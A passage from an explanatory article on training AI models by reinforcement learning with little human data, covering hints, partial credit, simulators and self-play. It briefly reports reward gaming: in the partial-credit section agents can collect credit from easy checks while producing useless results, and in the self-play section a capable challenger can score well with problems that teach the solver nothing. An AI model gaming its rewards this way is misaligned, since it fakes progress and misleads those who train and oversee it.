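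The single question seems to have mostly drawn out abilities the model already had. A different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained only five points from training on the same question and 2.4 from training on all 1,209. Wang and colleagues chose the sail question after training on the full set and ranking the questions by how much the model's success on them varied. The result shows that very little new data can be enough to improve a capable model, but it doesn't show how much is needed to teach a model mathematics.

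### Partial solutions and partial credit

If the model never solves a question, a designer can give it part of the solution. *QuestA* (2025) adds a partial solution to the question during training, and the model has to complete it. In the 20-move task, revealing the first ten moves cuts the expected number of random attempts from about a trillion to about a million. Similarly, in *QuestA*'s simplified analysis, a suitable hint can reduce the attempts needed for a correct answer from about N to roughly the square root of N.

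A hint can be much less than half a solution. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a problem about number bases in which 9b + 7 must be divisible by b + 7. Its weakest hint suggests rewriting the numbers in terms of b. A stronger one points to a useful subtraction:

9b + 7 − 9(b + 7) = −56

So b + 7 must divide 56. Since b must be greater than 9, it can only be 21 or 49, and the answer is their sum, 70. The hint makes it more likely that at least one attempt in the group succeeds, so that the group contains both successes and failures, and it leaves the reward unchanged.

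A model trained with hints may learn to rely on them, but it has to answer without them once training is over. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by training a second model to write the hints. The second model sees the question, one of the first model's failed attempts and a reference solution. It earns more reward for hints whose benefit is likely to carry over to questions without hints. People no longer have to write each hint, but the method still needs a correct solution.

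Partial credit is another way to learn from failed attempts. *T1* (2026) trained agents on long command-line tasks. Complete successes were too rare to learn from, so it rewarded agents for each requirement they met. If a task has ten checks, an attempt that passes six earns a different reward from one that passes three, instead of both scoring zero. This works only when tasks have enough separate checks, and at least one similar collection of tasks had too few. The reward also has to encourage finishing the task, since an agent can earn credit from easy checks even when its overall result is useless.

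### Where the human effort went

The amount and density of human involvement are both zero in a system trained with "zero human data", even though people may have worked on it for years.

| System | What people supplied |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go and a method of searching ahead |
| Ataraxos | The rules of Stratego and a very fast simulator |
| Generals.io agent | A simulator and a sequence of easier starting positions |
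| GIGAFLOW | Maps, vehicle physics, traffic lights and a nine-term reward |
| R1-Zero | The text behind the original model, questions with known answers and tests for computer code |

GIGAFLOW shows how much judgement can go into such work. Its designers limited red lights to ten seconds in training, because an agent that discounts later rewards may run a long red light rather than wait. They also removed the time penalty for stationary cars, which made agents more likely to wait. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their crashes and looked for those caused by simulator errors. Some came from gaps in the road less than a millimetre wide. Much like robot operators, they watched an agent fail and made corrections, but they corrected the simulator instead of the agent's actions.

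An hour spent on a simulator or an answer-checking program can improve every later attempt, while an hour at a robot's controls usually covers only that hour of training. Building such tools is therefore very attractive for long runs, but it requires a definition of success precise enough for a program to check. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward R1's answers in mathematics and coding. It had no such rules for helpfulness or safety, so it trained reward models on 66,000 comparisons labelled by another of its models and 106,000 responses marked as safe or unsafe.

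Models can also create their own problems, which may remove the need for people to supply them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets programming problems and a solver tries to solve them. The challenger earns the most for problems the solver can only just manage. However, eight attempts per problem are too few to reliably distinguish a very low success rate from zero, because a solver with a 1% success rate fails all eight attempts 92% of the time.

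A more serious difficulty is that a sufficiently capable challenger can score well by setting problems from which the solver learns nothing useful, and progress then stops. The proposed remedies are to tie the problems firmly to something outside the game and to limit the amount of self-play. This difficulty does not arise in Go, because the rules define winning and neither player can change them.
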